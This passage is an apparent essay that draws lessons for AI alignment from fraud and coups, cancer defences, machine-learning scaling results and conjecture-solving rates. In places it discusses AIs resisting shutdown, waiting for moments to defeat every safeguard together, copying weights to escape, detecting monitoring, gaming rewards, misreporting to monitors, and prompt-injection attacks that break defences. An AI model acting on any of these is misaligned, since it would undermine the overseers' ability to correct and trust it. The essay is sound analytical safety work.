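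Developers could similarly divide work among different AI models and have them watch one another. This would help less if the models could coordinate easily, and hardly at all if they were copies of one model with the same goals. The success rate of about 50% applies only to attempts that went ahead. Plotters try to act when they expect to win, and an AI that could wait patiently for such a moment might succeed more often.

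### Correcting the figures for AI

AIs differ from humans in several ways that make the human record too optimistic a guide to AI alignment. For example, even a corrupt executive or a military dictator needs food, breathable air and other people's work, which limits the damage he would want to do, but an AI might need none of these.

People also fear punishment. Suppose a fraud would bring $100,000 if it stayed hidden and has a one in three chance of coming to light. The fraud pays on average unless the penalty is more than $200,000, and losing a career or going to prison can easily cost that much. Developers can threaten an AI with retraining or shutdown, but the threat works only if the AI cares about its future, and an AI that cares has a reason to resist being retrained or shut down.

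Using copies of one AI model at many firms makes their losses more correlated. If 1,000 firms each have an independent 10% chance of fraud, the number of frauds will almost always be between 70 and 130. If copies of one model run all 1,000 firms and there is a 10% chance that the model is dishonest, the expected number of frauds is still 100, but there is a 10% chance that every firm is defrauded at once. One advantage of copying is that competition between many similar AIs could reduce the rents that any of them can extract.

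Other differences make the task easier for AI developers. They can train a model and retrain it if they dislike the result, whereas an employer cannot rewrite an applicant's motives. They can also repeat Nagin's experiment thousands of times, varying the apparent level of monitoring and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. And they can read a model's written reasoning and examine its weights, although they cannot yet explain most of what they find in the weights. These advantages could keep losses well below those of human firms, as long as the model cannot tell tests from real work or hide its reasons.

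Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest another kind of test, based on economists' work on job applicants. An employer can learn from a qualification if able applicants can earn it with less effort than others. Similarly, a well-aligned AI should lose less than a misaligned one by letting people overrule its decisions, because its goals are closer to theirs. A willingness to ask for human input could therefore be a sign of alignment. But a clever AI could ask only about decisions where it expected people to agree with it, so developers would have to look at which questions it asked as well as how many.

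The annual loss of 1.6% is a reasonable starting point for estimating the residual failure rate of AI agents that people can watch, correct and replace. It leaves out laziness and honest mistakes, which may cost more than fraud. It is not an estimate of the chance that a first critical try succeeds, because the firms in the data kept operating under laws that their executives could not overturn. Applying it to an AI that could overturn those laws assumes that the AI would choose not to. Coups are a closer comparison for that case, but they involve human agents who need other people's help.

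## How bodies keep their cells from turning cancerous

A human body has about 30 trillion cells, compared with the few thousand officers a ruler may have to worry about. Any cell that can divide could, for a while, leave more descendants by multiplying at the expense of the rest. Nearly all cells do a specialised job, and stop dividing and die when they should. Cancer develops when a line of cells breaks these rules and spreads. Biologists call this cheating, though cells have no intentions. *Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) defines cheating as a breakdown of shared rules that gives the cheating cell an advantage.

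About two in five Americans develop cancer in their lifetime. Five people have about 150 trillion cells between them, so roughly one cell in 75 trillion starts a cancer. This figure is crude, because most of those cells are red blood cells, which cannot divide, and because the body replaces many of the others repeatedly. But it shows how reliable each cell has to be for a body to last 80 years.

### Six safeguards

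Every body starts as a single fertilised egg, so its cells have almost identical genes. A liver cell that stops dividing loses nothing in evolutionary terms, because the body's eggs or sperm carry copies of its genes. Starting from one cell also keeps a child from inheriting mutant liver cells that multiplied at the expense of a parent's body.

The second safeguard is that the body sets aside the cells that will become eggs and sperm early in its development. A skin cell that multiplies out of control cannot produce eggs or sperm, so its descendants die with the body.

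These two arrangements remove the long-term gain from cheating, but not the short-term one. Mutations still occur, and cells that divide faster still outnumber their neighbours within one lifetime. Four more safeguards hold them back:

- Limits on division. Most specialised cells rarely or never divide, and cells check their DNA for damage before they do. The ends of a cell's chromosomes also shorten at each division until the cell stops for good, unless it makes telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds them.
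- Programmed cell death. A cell that is damaged, or that starts dividing when it should not, can destroy itself.
- Tissue structure. Many cells sit in sheets on a membrane that a tumour has to break through before it can spread. In the gut, most cells of the lining fall off within a week and take their mutations with them.
- Immune surveillance. Immune cells kill cells that display abnormal proteins. People who take drugs to suppress their immune system after an organ transplant develop cancer about twice as often as others.

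Complex bodies have evolved at least seven times, among animals, plants, fungi and algae. Aktipis and colleagues found that every form of multicellular life sometimes has cells that fail to take up their proper specialised role, so none of these lineages prevents the problem perfectly. *Physical foundations of biological complexity* (2018) argues that cheater cells are inevitable and that controlling them has a drawback. A body could let vigorous cells replace worn-out ones, but vigorous division also produces tumours. On this view, ageing is partly a result of suppressing cancer.

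### Why cancer rises so steeply with age

In the early 1950s, researchers noticed that cancer deaths among adults rose with about the sixth power of age, so doubling a person's age multiplies their yearly risk of dying of cancer by about 2⁶, or 64. *The age distribution of cancer and a multi-stage theory of carcinogenesis* (Armitage and Doll, 1954) examined the explanation that several separate things have to go wrong in the same cell.

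Suppose a cell becomes cancerous only after k changes in a fixed order, and each change has a small chance u of occurring in any year. By age t, the chance that one particular change has occurred is about ut, so the chance that the first k − 1 have all occurred is about (ut)ᵏ⁻¹. They can occur in (k − 1)! different orders, and only one is right. The last change must then happen in the current year, which has a chance of u. For a body with N cells at risk, this gives:

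yearly cancer rate ≈ N × uᵏ × tᵏ⁻¹ / (k − 1)!

Everything except t is constant, so the rate rises with age to the power k − 1. A sixth power therefore implies seven changes.

Armitage and Doll compared this model with death rates for 17 types of cancer in England and Wales. For cancers of the digestive system, death rates rose in proportion to age raised to a power between 4.97 and 6.48. Lung, breast and several other cancers fitted less well, and Armitage and Doll attributed this to changes in smoking and hormones over people's lives.

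They did not claim to have proved that there are seven stages. Fewer would be enough if one of the changes became more likely with age. Strokes and stomach ulcers also rise with age in a similar way, although they probably have other causes. *The two "hit" and multiple "hit" theories of carcinogenesis* (Ashley, 1969) reports that three years later they published an alternative that needed only two changes. Two can be enough if the first makes a cell multiply, because many more cells are then exposed to the second. Later estimates of the number of mutations that drive a human cancer range from one to ten, depending on the type. The age curve is good evidence that cancer usually needs more than one failure, but weak evidence of how many.

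In this model, safeguards can also wear out unnoticed. At 35, each change has had half as much time to occur as at 70, but the cancer rate is 1/64 as high. A low rate of cancer at 35 therefore does not show that most safeguards are intact. AI developers who rely on several layers of protection would have the same problem if they counted only the failures that got past every layer. They would learn more by recording how often each layer fails, even when another layer catches the problem.

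### Seven barriers and one shared fault

Suppose a cell has to get past k barriers to become cancerous, and each barrier fails independently with probability p. The chance that all of them fail is pᵏ. With seven barriers that each fail 1% of the time, that chance is 0.01⁷, or one in 100 trillion. A body of 30 trillion cells would then have 0.3 cancers on average, and a 26% chance of at least one. An eighth barrier would reduce that 26% to 0.3%, while removing one of the seven would raise the average to about 30 cancers per body.

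Now suppose that one cell in a million has a fault that disables four of the seven barriers at once. The chance that the other three all fail in such a cell is also one in a million. Multiplying the two gives any given cell a one-in-a-trillion chance of becoming cancerous this way, so the body can again expect about 30 cancers, a hundred times as many as without the fault. Adding an eighth barrier would hardly help if the same fault disabled it too.

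In real cells, the gene TP53 is a weak point of this kind. It carries the instructions for p53, a protein that helps stop damaged cells from dividing, repair their DNA and trigger their death. *What Animal Cancers teach us about Human Biology* reports that TP53 is mutated in more than half of all cancers. *Cancer and ageing in mice and men* describes another way failures can become linked, in which an early mutation damages the cell's repair system and makes later mutations more likely.

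Separately written versions of a program also tend to fail together. Developers who rely on several AI safeguards should therefore look for faults that could disable more than one of them at once, even if such faults are very rare.

### Do bigger animals get more cancer?

Humans and mice don't have very different risks of cancer, although humans have about 1,000 times as many cells and live about 30 times as long. If each change were equally likely in both species, the multistage model with seven stages would predict a yearly cancer rate in old humans 1,000 × 30⁶, or about 700 billion, times that in old mice. This puzzle is called Peto's paradox, after the epidemiologist Richard Peto, and the usual explanation is that large, long-lived animals have evolved better defences.

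If elephants had human defences against cancer, 96% of them would develop it, according to *What Animal Cancers teach us about Human Biology*. *Chromosome‐level Asian elephant genome assembly and comparative genomics of long‐lived mammals* cites an estimate that cancer kills 4.81% of elephants, compared with 11% to 25% of people. Elephants have about 20 copies of the gene TP53, where humans have one, and elephant cells die more readily than human cells when their DNA is damaged. *The Role of TP53 in Adaptation and Evolution* reports that mice given extra copies of TP53 also resist cancer. But the extra copies are probably not the whole explanation, since *Rapid evolution of genes with anti-cancer functions* found signs of natural selection in 496 elephant genes.

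Other species rely on different defences. *Insights into a long life without cancer* (Paniagua and Joyce, 2026) explains that bowhead whales are unusually good at repairing DNA. Rodents heavier than 10 kilograms have telomerase switched off in most tissues.

Large comparisons across species disagree about whether cancer risk is still linked to body size. Vincze, Colchero and colleagues (2021), in *Cancer risk across mammals*, used zoo records of 110,148 adult mammals from 191 species, with post-mortem results for 11,840 of them. The risk of dying from cancer fell by about 3% with each doubling of body weight, a change too small to distinguish from no effect. They found cancer in almost every species with more than 82 post-mortem records. One exception was the blackbuck, an antelope with no cancers in 196 records, but by the rule of three its true rate could be as high as 1.5%.

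Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, reached the opposite conclusion from 263 species of amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, finding that malignant tumours were more common in larger species. However, birds and mammals whose size had changed quickly during their evolution had fewer than their size would suggest. The Asian elephant's rate was 56% lower, the same as expected for an animal a tenth of its weight, such as a tiger.

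Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025), in *Paradoxical indeed*, replied that a modest rise does not refute Peto, who had predicted that risk should grow with the number of cells. They pointed out that a fast-growing lineage might outpace its defences for a time. The data are poor even for elephants, since the two studies they cite put the share with malignant tumours at 0.4% and 14.6%.

In *Towards a more robust comparative oncology*, Dujon, Biro and colleagues (2025) then reanalysed several sets of records. Heavier mammals had more malignant tumours in one set and fewer cancer deaths in another. Both results could be true because many tumours never kill, and zoos may take better care of their large animals. But when the researchers shuffled the number of post-mortems among species, each pattern sometimes disappeared. They concluded that the data can neither confirm nor reject the paradox.

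Researchers disagree about whether the remaining effect of body size on cancer risk is slightly positive, slightly negative or zero. Any of these is tiny compared with the effect the model predicts if all species had equally good defences, so larger species must have better defences.

Within a species, cancer risk does rise with size. Taller people get more cancer, and *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis* reports that larger dog breeds die of it more often, at rates that fit a model with four mutations. A likely reason is that breeders enlarged dogs too quickly for stronger defences to evolve. AI companies that run many more copies of a model each year, for longer tasks, are scaling up in a way that is closer to dog breeding than to the evolution of elephants. Failures will probably become more common unless these companies improve their safeguards at the same pace.

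### What people conclude for AI

*Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) draws design principles from immunology and computer security. For example, it recommends restraining detectors that are too quick to report misalignment, much as the body removes or suppresses immune cells that would attack healthy tissue.

Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the AI company Softmax, proposes "organic alignment", in which AI agents would learn to act as parts of a larger whole, as cells do. He expects its failures to resemble cancer, whereas failures of top-down control resemble coups. He accepts that such a group would also need something like an immune system. A critic replied that this defence might be useless if attacking is much easier than defending. The critic also doubted that evolution's reliance on organic alignment is much evidence for it, because evolution cannot design anything from the top down.

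*Alignment Is to a Virtual Governor* (2026) argues that in a decentralised system the parts align with the relationships that coordinate them, such as electrical signals between cells or prices in a market. That seems a fair description of bodies, but they are an imperfect model for AI alignment because cells serve the whole they belong to, while developers want AI systems to serve people. A tiger's cells cooperate well, but the tiger is still dangerous to people. Similarly, AIs that had learned to cooperate with one another could be harder to control than those that had not.

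### Correcting the record for alignment

Cancer defences took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, but alignment need not take that long. Engineers can work much faster than evolution because they can diagnose faults, while evolution depends on chance mutations and on the deaths of animals with weaker defences. However, evolution could continue after countless animals died because others survived to reproduce, whereas there is only one human civilisation to experiment on.

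The record is more useful as a guide to how often a system with many copies and several layers of protection still fails. Which rate to use depends on how far the harm from one failure can spread. The rate per cell, one in 75 trillion, is the right comparison if a faulty AI copy can damage only its own task. If one copy could do irreparable harm, the right comparison is the rate per body, about 40%, and using the per-cell rate would make the safeguards look far better than they are.

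The 40% may be too pessimistic in one respect. Natural selection does little to prevent cancers that appear after an animal has finished reproducing, while a designer could care as much about late failures as early ones.

Two other differences are more worrying. Cells cannot plan or wait for a better moment, and a mutation that defeats one barrier usually does nothing to the next. An AI that understood its safeguards could wait, and it could look for a single action that defeated all of them, so barriers that fail independently in a body might fail together in an AI.

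A cancer also normally dies with its host, so its adaptations are lost and the next cancer has to start again. The exceptions are transmissible cancers, whose cells pass from one animal to another. *Cancer as a Form of Runaway Polarization* lists cases in Tasmanian devils, dogs and some sea creatures, and says that they are extremely rare in humans. The cancer in dogs has outlived its first host by thousands of years. Surviving in this way could be normal for software, because a misaligned model that copied its weights to another computer would keep everything it had learned about getting past safeguards.

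## Machine learning problems that scale solved and did not solve

Rockets, drugs and bodies only partly resemble AI, but machine learning has its own record. Several times, researchers have identified a problem that seemed to need new ideas, and companies have then scaled up their models with more computation, data and parameters. Some of these problems disappeared within a few years, while others are still unsolved after more than a decade. If the parts of alignment resemble the problems that disappeared, scaling may solve much of alignment without anyone working on it directly.

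The table gives a dated scorecard. The year after each problem is roughly when researchers described it.

| Problem | Prediction | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun puzzles (2010) | Programs will need common-sense knowledge | 90% correct in November 2019 |
| Inverse-scaling tasks (2022) | Larger models may keep doing worse | 7 of 11 trends turned upwards by November 2022 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Scale will not be enough without new ideas | 95% in September 2026, by OpenAI's own account |
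| Adversarial examples (2013) | Better models will stop falling for them | The most robust model still fails on a quarter of images (survey of July 2026) |
| Prompt injection (2022) | Larger models will remain vulnerable | Attacks beat most of 12 defences over 90% of the time (October 2025) |
| Confident falsehoods (2021) | Larger models will repeat more of them | Fewer common misconceptions by 2024, but false reports by agents in 2026 |
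| Reward gaming (by 2016) | Stronger models will find more gaps | Agents attacked a company to learn how their scorer worked (July 2026) |

### Pronouns and coloured grids

In 2010 the AI researcher Hector Levesque proposed a test of whether a program understands ordinary language. One item reads, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large." The program must identify what is too large. Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase, so a rule such as choosing the nearest noun will get one version wrong. Researchers call these pairs Winograd schemas, and Levesque expected that a program would need a body of common-sense knowledge to solve them.

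*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that no program did much better than guessing at a contest in 2016. In May 2019 a language model with extra training on similar puzzles reached 72.5% accuracy, and by November another had reached 90.1%.

Some people had expected this. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of puzzle without solving understanding. Another researcher thought a smart graduate student could beat the test, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance. He and his co-authors, some of whom had helped create the test, now accept that a program can pass it without having common sense. Anyone who predicts that scale will or won't solve a problem should therefore say beforehand whether they mean the test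 or the ability it is meant to measure.

Models improved even faster on ARC-AGI-2, a test in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Models scored about 3% in May 2025, and OpenAI reported 95% in September 2026. We can't tell from these scores how much of the gain came from scale and how much from new training methods.

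### Tasks on which larger models did worse

In 2022 a group of researchers offered prizes for tasks on which language models get worse as they grow, a pattern called inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the contest drew 99 entries, of which 11 won prizes. One winning task added "not" to ordinary questions, such as whether a beagle is not a type of dog or not a type of pigeon. Small models did no better than random guessing, and many larger ones did worse, apparently because they answered as if the "not" weren't there.

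In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) then tested the 11 tasks on a Google model trained with about five times as much computation as any in the contest. Performance fell with model size and then rose again on six tasks, rose throughout on one, and kept falling on the other four. Adding a single worked example to the prompt stopped the decline on those four.

Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier task that distracts from it. A small model can do neither, a medium-sized model does only the easy one, and a large model can ignore the distraction. In another task, models had to judge whether a bet was wise after seeing examples in which every wise bet happened to win. Accuracy fell as size increased across three GPT-3 models, and fell again for GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 got every answer right.

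Wei and colleagues point out that performance on a task can turn upward with scale without the task being solved. On several tasks their largest model did no better than their smallest, and on the questions with "not" even the best model was close to chance. New failures can also replace the old ones. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that the contest's tasks caused little trouble for models that reason at length before answering, but it also introduced new tasks on which longer reasoning made the answers worse.

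### Images that fool a classifier

In 2013 researchers discovered that they could make a neural network misclassify a photograph by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Such altered images are called adversarial examples. A common argument in debates about AI safety is that scale will solve this problem, because a truly intelligent system would not be fooled by such trivial changes.

Scale has not so far solved adversarial attacks on image models, in which an attacker slightly alters an image so that the model misclassifies it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 image models trained to resist these attacks. On a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the most robust model gets 93.6% of the unaltered photographs right, but 75.3% when an attacker can change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. The best ordinary model gets 99.5% of the unaltered photographs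 right.

The 75.3% is still a large improvement. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tested an ordinary network that classified 94.8% of unaltered photographs correctly but none under attack. Most of the improvement since 2013 came from developers changing what they train for, by including attacked images in the training data. However, Bunzel found that robust models are on average about 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered photographs than ordinary models of similar design. The models in this part of the survey date from 2018 to 2024, so the count provides little evidence about the largest recent systems.

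Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. Each small photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers, which makes it a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. Real photographs of cats vary in only about 10 to 20 independent directions. But the researchers also collected images that an ordinary network confidently classified as cats. Those images varied in about 3,060 directions, and most of them look like noise to people.

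The images a network classifies as cats form a region that extends in nearly every direction of the space of possible images, so it passes close to every image, including any photograph of a dog. In a simplified model, each direction a region doesn't cover adds an average of one-sixth to the squared distance between it and a random image. The squared distance is about 500 for a region that covers few directions and about 50 for one that covers nearly all of them, compared with 512 between two random images.

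Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were harder to fool, as the explanation predicts, but even the most robust were far from the human figure. Part of the spread may come from the method, because each search for a "cat" started from random noise. Salvatore and colleagues describe the problem as a warm-up for alignment, which requires good behaviour over a far larger range of inputs.

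### Attacks on language models and Go programs

In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI reads while working for someone else. McKenzie and colleagues wrote in 2023 that this weakness was likely to keep growing with scale, because training did not teach models to distinguish their instructions from the other text they read. They thought marking the parts of the input separately might help.

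Developers have since published many defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 of them against attackers who adapted to each defence. Most of the defences were originally reported to stop almost all attacks, but the new attacks broke all 12, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. If the 12 were a random sample, we could be 95% confident that no more than 22% of such defences would survive the same kind of testing. They were not random, but the result is still much worse than the cryptographic record, in which about half of new designs had no known break after six years.

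A model far better than people at its task can still be vulnerable to attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) uses the board game Go to test this because programs play it at a superhuman level, the rules allow few moves, and the programs are trained specifically to beat an opponent. Earlier researchers had found that a much weaker program could beat a leading Go program, KataGo, by luring it into forming a ring of stones and then capturing the ring. Amateurs can easily learn to defend against this.

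Tseng and colleagues tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer added positions from the attack to its training. It then never lost to the original attacker, but after retraining, the attacker won 92% of games. The retraining took 8% of the computation spent on the defence.
- The researchers put a program through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and the program learned to resist. A new attacker then won 81% of games, using less than 5% of the computation spent on the defended program.
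- They replaced the program's neural network with one of a different design, and versions of the same attack still worked.

Letting the defended program look further ahead before each move helped, but did not make it safe. An attacker from the final round still won 42% of games when the program searched about a thousand times more positions than it needs for superhuman play.

### Falsehoods and gamed rewards

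In 2021 researchers published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Larger models did worse on it, presumably because they had learned more of what people wrongly believe. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) later found that more capable models usually scored higher.

However, a model can get better at answering questions without getting better at admitting when it does not know the answer. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure of its answer averages 0.3 points by guessing and none by saying "I don't know", so training on such a test rewards confident guesses at every level of ability. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, and saying "I don't know" scores better. Developers can change the scoring this way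 at any scale, but they have to do it deliberately because scaling up a model does not change how it is scored.

Longer reasoning is not a reliable remedy either. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that it did not consistently help on questions that depend on knowing facts. Far more capable systems still make false reports. One of OpenAI's coding agents made one about its monitor, although a single case cannot show how common such reports are.

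Reward gaming also persists, as ChatGPT's goblins and the attack on Hugging Face showed. Whether scale makes it worse depends partly on which tasks developers set. Suppose tricks exist for 5% of tasks, and a model looks for one only when it can't do the task honestly. A weak model fails at 60% of tasks and spots one trick in ten, so it games 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.3% of them. A strong model fails at only 5% but spots nine tricks in ten, so it games about 0.2%. If developers give the strong model harder work and it fails at 60% of that too, it games 2.7%. Gaming could therefore fall on the old tasks while becoming nine times as common in the work companies assign.

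Better graders would help, but scale doesn't automatically produce them. Developers often train a model using a second model, called a reward model, that scores its answers. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared three reward models of different sizes. The mid-sized one was generally the hardest to fool, and one kind of attack succeeded more often as the models got larger.

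### A rule and its exceptions

These cases suggest that scale fixes problems when training rewards the right behavior, but leaves failures that training does not measure or that someone searches for. In the broadest test of this idea, Ren and colleagues combined the results of 12 ability tests, including a larger descendant of the Winograd schemas, into a single capability score for each of 26 chat models. They checked whether the models that ranked higher on capability also ranked higher on various safety measures. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were in the same order, and −100% would mean they were in reverse order.

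| Safety measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising ethical considerations | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Resisting three kinds of jailbreak | −28% to −43% |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −50% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | −67% |

For comparison, American students' maths scores on two entrance exams, the SAT and the ACT, correlate at about 82%. Ren and colleagues conclude that roughly half of the safety tests they examined largely measure general ability. They warn of what they call "safetywashing", in which companies can present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety. They advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that scale will not fix.

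Results from image models give good support to the part of the rule about searching. Accuracy on a fixed set of naturally confusing photographs rose almost exactly in line with general accuracy, with a correlation of 97.9%. When an attacker altered images to fool the specific model being tested, the correlation between accuracy on those images and general accuracy was −41.8%.

Flattery doesn't quite fit the rule, because it got worse as models grew instead of staying the same. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so training on their approval could reward flattery. But the trend was almost as strong in models that had only learned to predict text, which suggests that imitation also contributes. Scale seems to strengthen whatever training rewards, including behaviour nobody wanted.

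Training a model to predict internet text should reward it for repeating popular misconceptions, but among models trained only this way, the more capable ones repeated fewer. Scale also gives some protection against attackers. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) cites studies in which image models became more robust with more data and larger networks. It also cites a study suggesting that language models resist attacks better when they compute for longer before answering. But some of the image studies concluded that scale alone would not be a full solution, and attackers can use more computation too.

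Go is an exception of the opposite kind, since training rewarded winning, which was exactly what people wanted, yet the programs still lost from some positions. They had learned by playing copies of themselves, which rarely set up those positions. The rule that scale fixes what training rewards therefore needs a further condition, that the situation is like those that occur in training.

Training a model to predict text should also reward well-calibrated probabilities, because it penalizes a confident wrong prediction more than a hesitant one. Yet in models trained only to predict text, Ren and colleagues found almost no correlation (2.5%) between a model's accuracy on a set of exam questions and how closely its confidence matched that accuracy.

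A rule with this many conditions could explain almost any result after the fact. It is useful only when people apply it in advance, as McKenzie and colleagues did with prompt injection. The test of 12 defences fits their prediction that the weakness would last, but it did not compare models of different sizes, so it can't confirm that scale makes the weakness worse.

### Which parts of alignment scale might solve

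Knowing what people want is a good candidate for a problem that scale solved. The text that models learn from contains many human judgments, and models' ability to recognise ethical considerations improved with general capability about as closely as any ordinary skill did. A developer who worries that an AI will misunderstand a request probably needs to do little more than wait for a better model.

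Reliably acting on that knowledge looks more like the problems that scale did not solve. In the table, the measures of behaviour got worse as the measures of knowledge improved, although only two of the behaviour measures cover situations where nobody is attacking the model. Ren and colleagues caution against relying on the distinction between knowledge and behaviour without testing it. The attack on Hugging Face supports the distinction, since the agents often acknowledged that they were exceeding their task.

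It is harder to tell whether scale will solve other parts of alignment. It could solve the problem of getting models to admit uncertainty wherever developers can check answers and penalise overconfidence. It seems less likely to solve the problem of supervising work that people cannot check themselves. Ren and colleagues found that scores on two tests often used in research on this problem had correlations of 78% and 89% with capability, so a higher score may only mean that the model is more capable.

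The hardest part may be how a model behaves when it could get away with misbehaving. Training cannot directly reward behaviour that is never observed, and a model looking for such an opportunity would be running its own search. McKenzie and colleagues point out that larger models may be better at telling when someone is monitoring them, so behaviour could improve with scale for a while and then get worse.

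The 26 chat models also came from different companies with different training methods, so the correlations don't isolate the effect of scale. Some correlations may have changed since, because the models are much weaker than those of late 2026.

### How far to trust the scorecard

The record is most useful for estimating calendar time, but an average would be misleading. Winograd schemas went from near chance to 90% in just over three years, and ARC-AGI-2 went from 3% to 95% in about 16 months, while adversarial examples have remained unsolved for 13 years. Alignment needs all its essential parts, so it takes as long as the slowest one. If researchers work on five parts at once, and four take three years but the last takes 13, alignment takes 13 years. Anyone who cites ARC-AGI-2 as a forecast for alignment assumes that no essential part of alignment resembles adversarial examples.

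Adversarial examples have remained unsolved for 13 years, but this doesn't prove that alignment will take at least as long. Image researchers count any tiny alteration that causes an error as a failure, however little harm it would do. Developers of an AI agent can also limit who sends it input and what it can do, and they can correct any failure that isn't irreversible.

The seven problems in the scorecard can't give a reliable success rate, because hindsight shaped the list. People remember Winograd schemas because models solved them so suddenly, and adversarial examples because they remain unsolved. The list omits problems that faded slowly or that researchers abandoned.

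The inverse-scaling contest comes closer to a fair sample, since its organisers chose the 11 tasks before anyone knew how the larger Google model would do. Seven of the 11 trends (64%) turned upwards. But the organisers had picked tasks because models were getting worse at them, so some would probably have looked better on the next model by chance. They reduced this problem by checking each task on models that the entrants had not seen.

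Developers could make a better scorecard by recording their predictions before the results are known. They could list the alignment failures of today's models, state which ones they expect scale to fix and what score would count as fixed, and test each new generation of models against the list.

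## Routine engineering or unpredictable breakthroughs

Image researchers have worked on adversarial examples for 13 years without solving them, and nobody knows whether a solution will take more work of the same kind or an idea no one has had yet. People also disagree about which of the two alignment will need.

In routine engineering, each unit of effort brings a fairly steady gain. A team that halves a failure rate every year cuts it from 10% to about 0.01% in ten years, and anyone can extend the trend after the first three years. A problem that needs a breakthrough may show almost no progress for decades, until someone finds a different way of thinking about it, so three years without progress are a poor guide to whether the fourth will bring any.

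### How long conjectures last

Mathematics has the best-dated record of problems that may need a new idea. A conjecture is a statement that someone has proposed but nobody has proved or disproved. In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, Hisano and Sornette (2012) studied 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list. Mathematicians had settled 60 of them by January 2012. The data fit a simple model in which every open conjecture has a 1% chance of being solved each year, for an average wait of 100 years. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, a study for the research group AI Impacts, Bergal used a similar list and found a half-life of 117 years, which she rounds to about 100.

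A half-life is the time it takes for half the conjectures to fall, and it is shorter than the average wait because a few conjectures last for centuries. Hisano and Sornette's rate implies a half-life of about 69 years. If the half-life is h, the chance of a solution within t years is:

1 − 2^(−t/h)

With a half-life of 100 years, the chance of a solution within ten years is 1 − 2^(−0.1), or about 7%. A half-life of 69 years gives 10% and one of 117 years gives 6%, so the disagreement between the two studies makes little difference over a decade.

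If the yearly chance of a solution is constant, a conjecture that has survived for 50 years is no more likely to be solved in the next year than a new one. In 2012, Hisano and Sornette put the chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024 at 41%. The problem, which dates from 1971, asks whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Their figure matches the model's chance of a solution in the 53 years from 1971 to 2024, but the problem had already survived 41 of those years. The same model gives only an 11% chance for the remaining 12 years, and nobody settled the problem in that time.

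Both lists are biased. An earlier forecast for P versus NP used 18 solved problems and no open ones, which makes waits look far too short. If mathematicians posed 100 problems 50 years ago and the half-life is 100 years, they will have solved about 29 by now, after an average of 24 years, while the true average wait for all 100 is 144 years.

Fame biases the lists in the opposite direction, because people remember conjectures that resisted everyone and rarely write a Wikipedia entry about a question answered after three years. Hisano and Sornette suspect that their list is missing many conjectures that lasted from a few years to a few decades. They also warn that the number of mathematicians has grown too much for any constant rate to be reliable, and conclude that the data are too limited for a firm answer.

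The 7% is therefore a rough estimate of the chance of solving, within ten years, a problem that depends on one missing idea as hard to find as the proof of a famous conjecture. If alignment needed three such ideas and they were independent, the chance of finding all three in ten years would be about 0.03%. Anyone who quotes 7% as the chance of solving alignment in a decade is assuming that alignment depends on just one such idea.

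### Rutherford and Szilard

Experts have often been wrong about whether a breakthrough in their field is near. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard, who was in London, read a newspaper report of the speech and soon thought of a way it might be done, in which one neutron would split an atom and release two more neutrons. He applied for a patent in 1934.

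Szilard had the right idea but couldn't find an element that behaved as he needed. In late December 1938 he told the British Admiralty that the patent no longer seemed worth keeping. He didn't know that two chemists in Berlin had just found signs that neutrons split uranium. Szilard later recalled that even after that discovery, Fermi told him and the physicist Isidor Rabi that the chance of a chain reaction was about 10%. Fermi started the first reactor less than four years later.

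Within a few years, the field went from depending on an unpredictable breakthrough to doing mostly routine engineering. Before the discovery of fission in Berlin, more money would have done little unless someone had happened to spend it on uranium. Afterwards, engineers could list most of the remaining problems and work through them.

The story is famous because Rutherford was wrong, and people rarely retell the occasions when a sceptical expert was right. Optimists make mistakes too. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha wrongly predicted that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades. The two cases suggest giving little weight to any expert's confidence about whether alignment researchers are close to finding what they need, and Rutherford's mistake doesn't show that they are close.

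### Open problems that AI has solved

The historical rates come from problems that people worked on without capable AI, and in 2026 those rates stopped being a good guide to mathematics. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten of the hundreds of open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had only found existing papers with the answers, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

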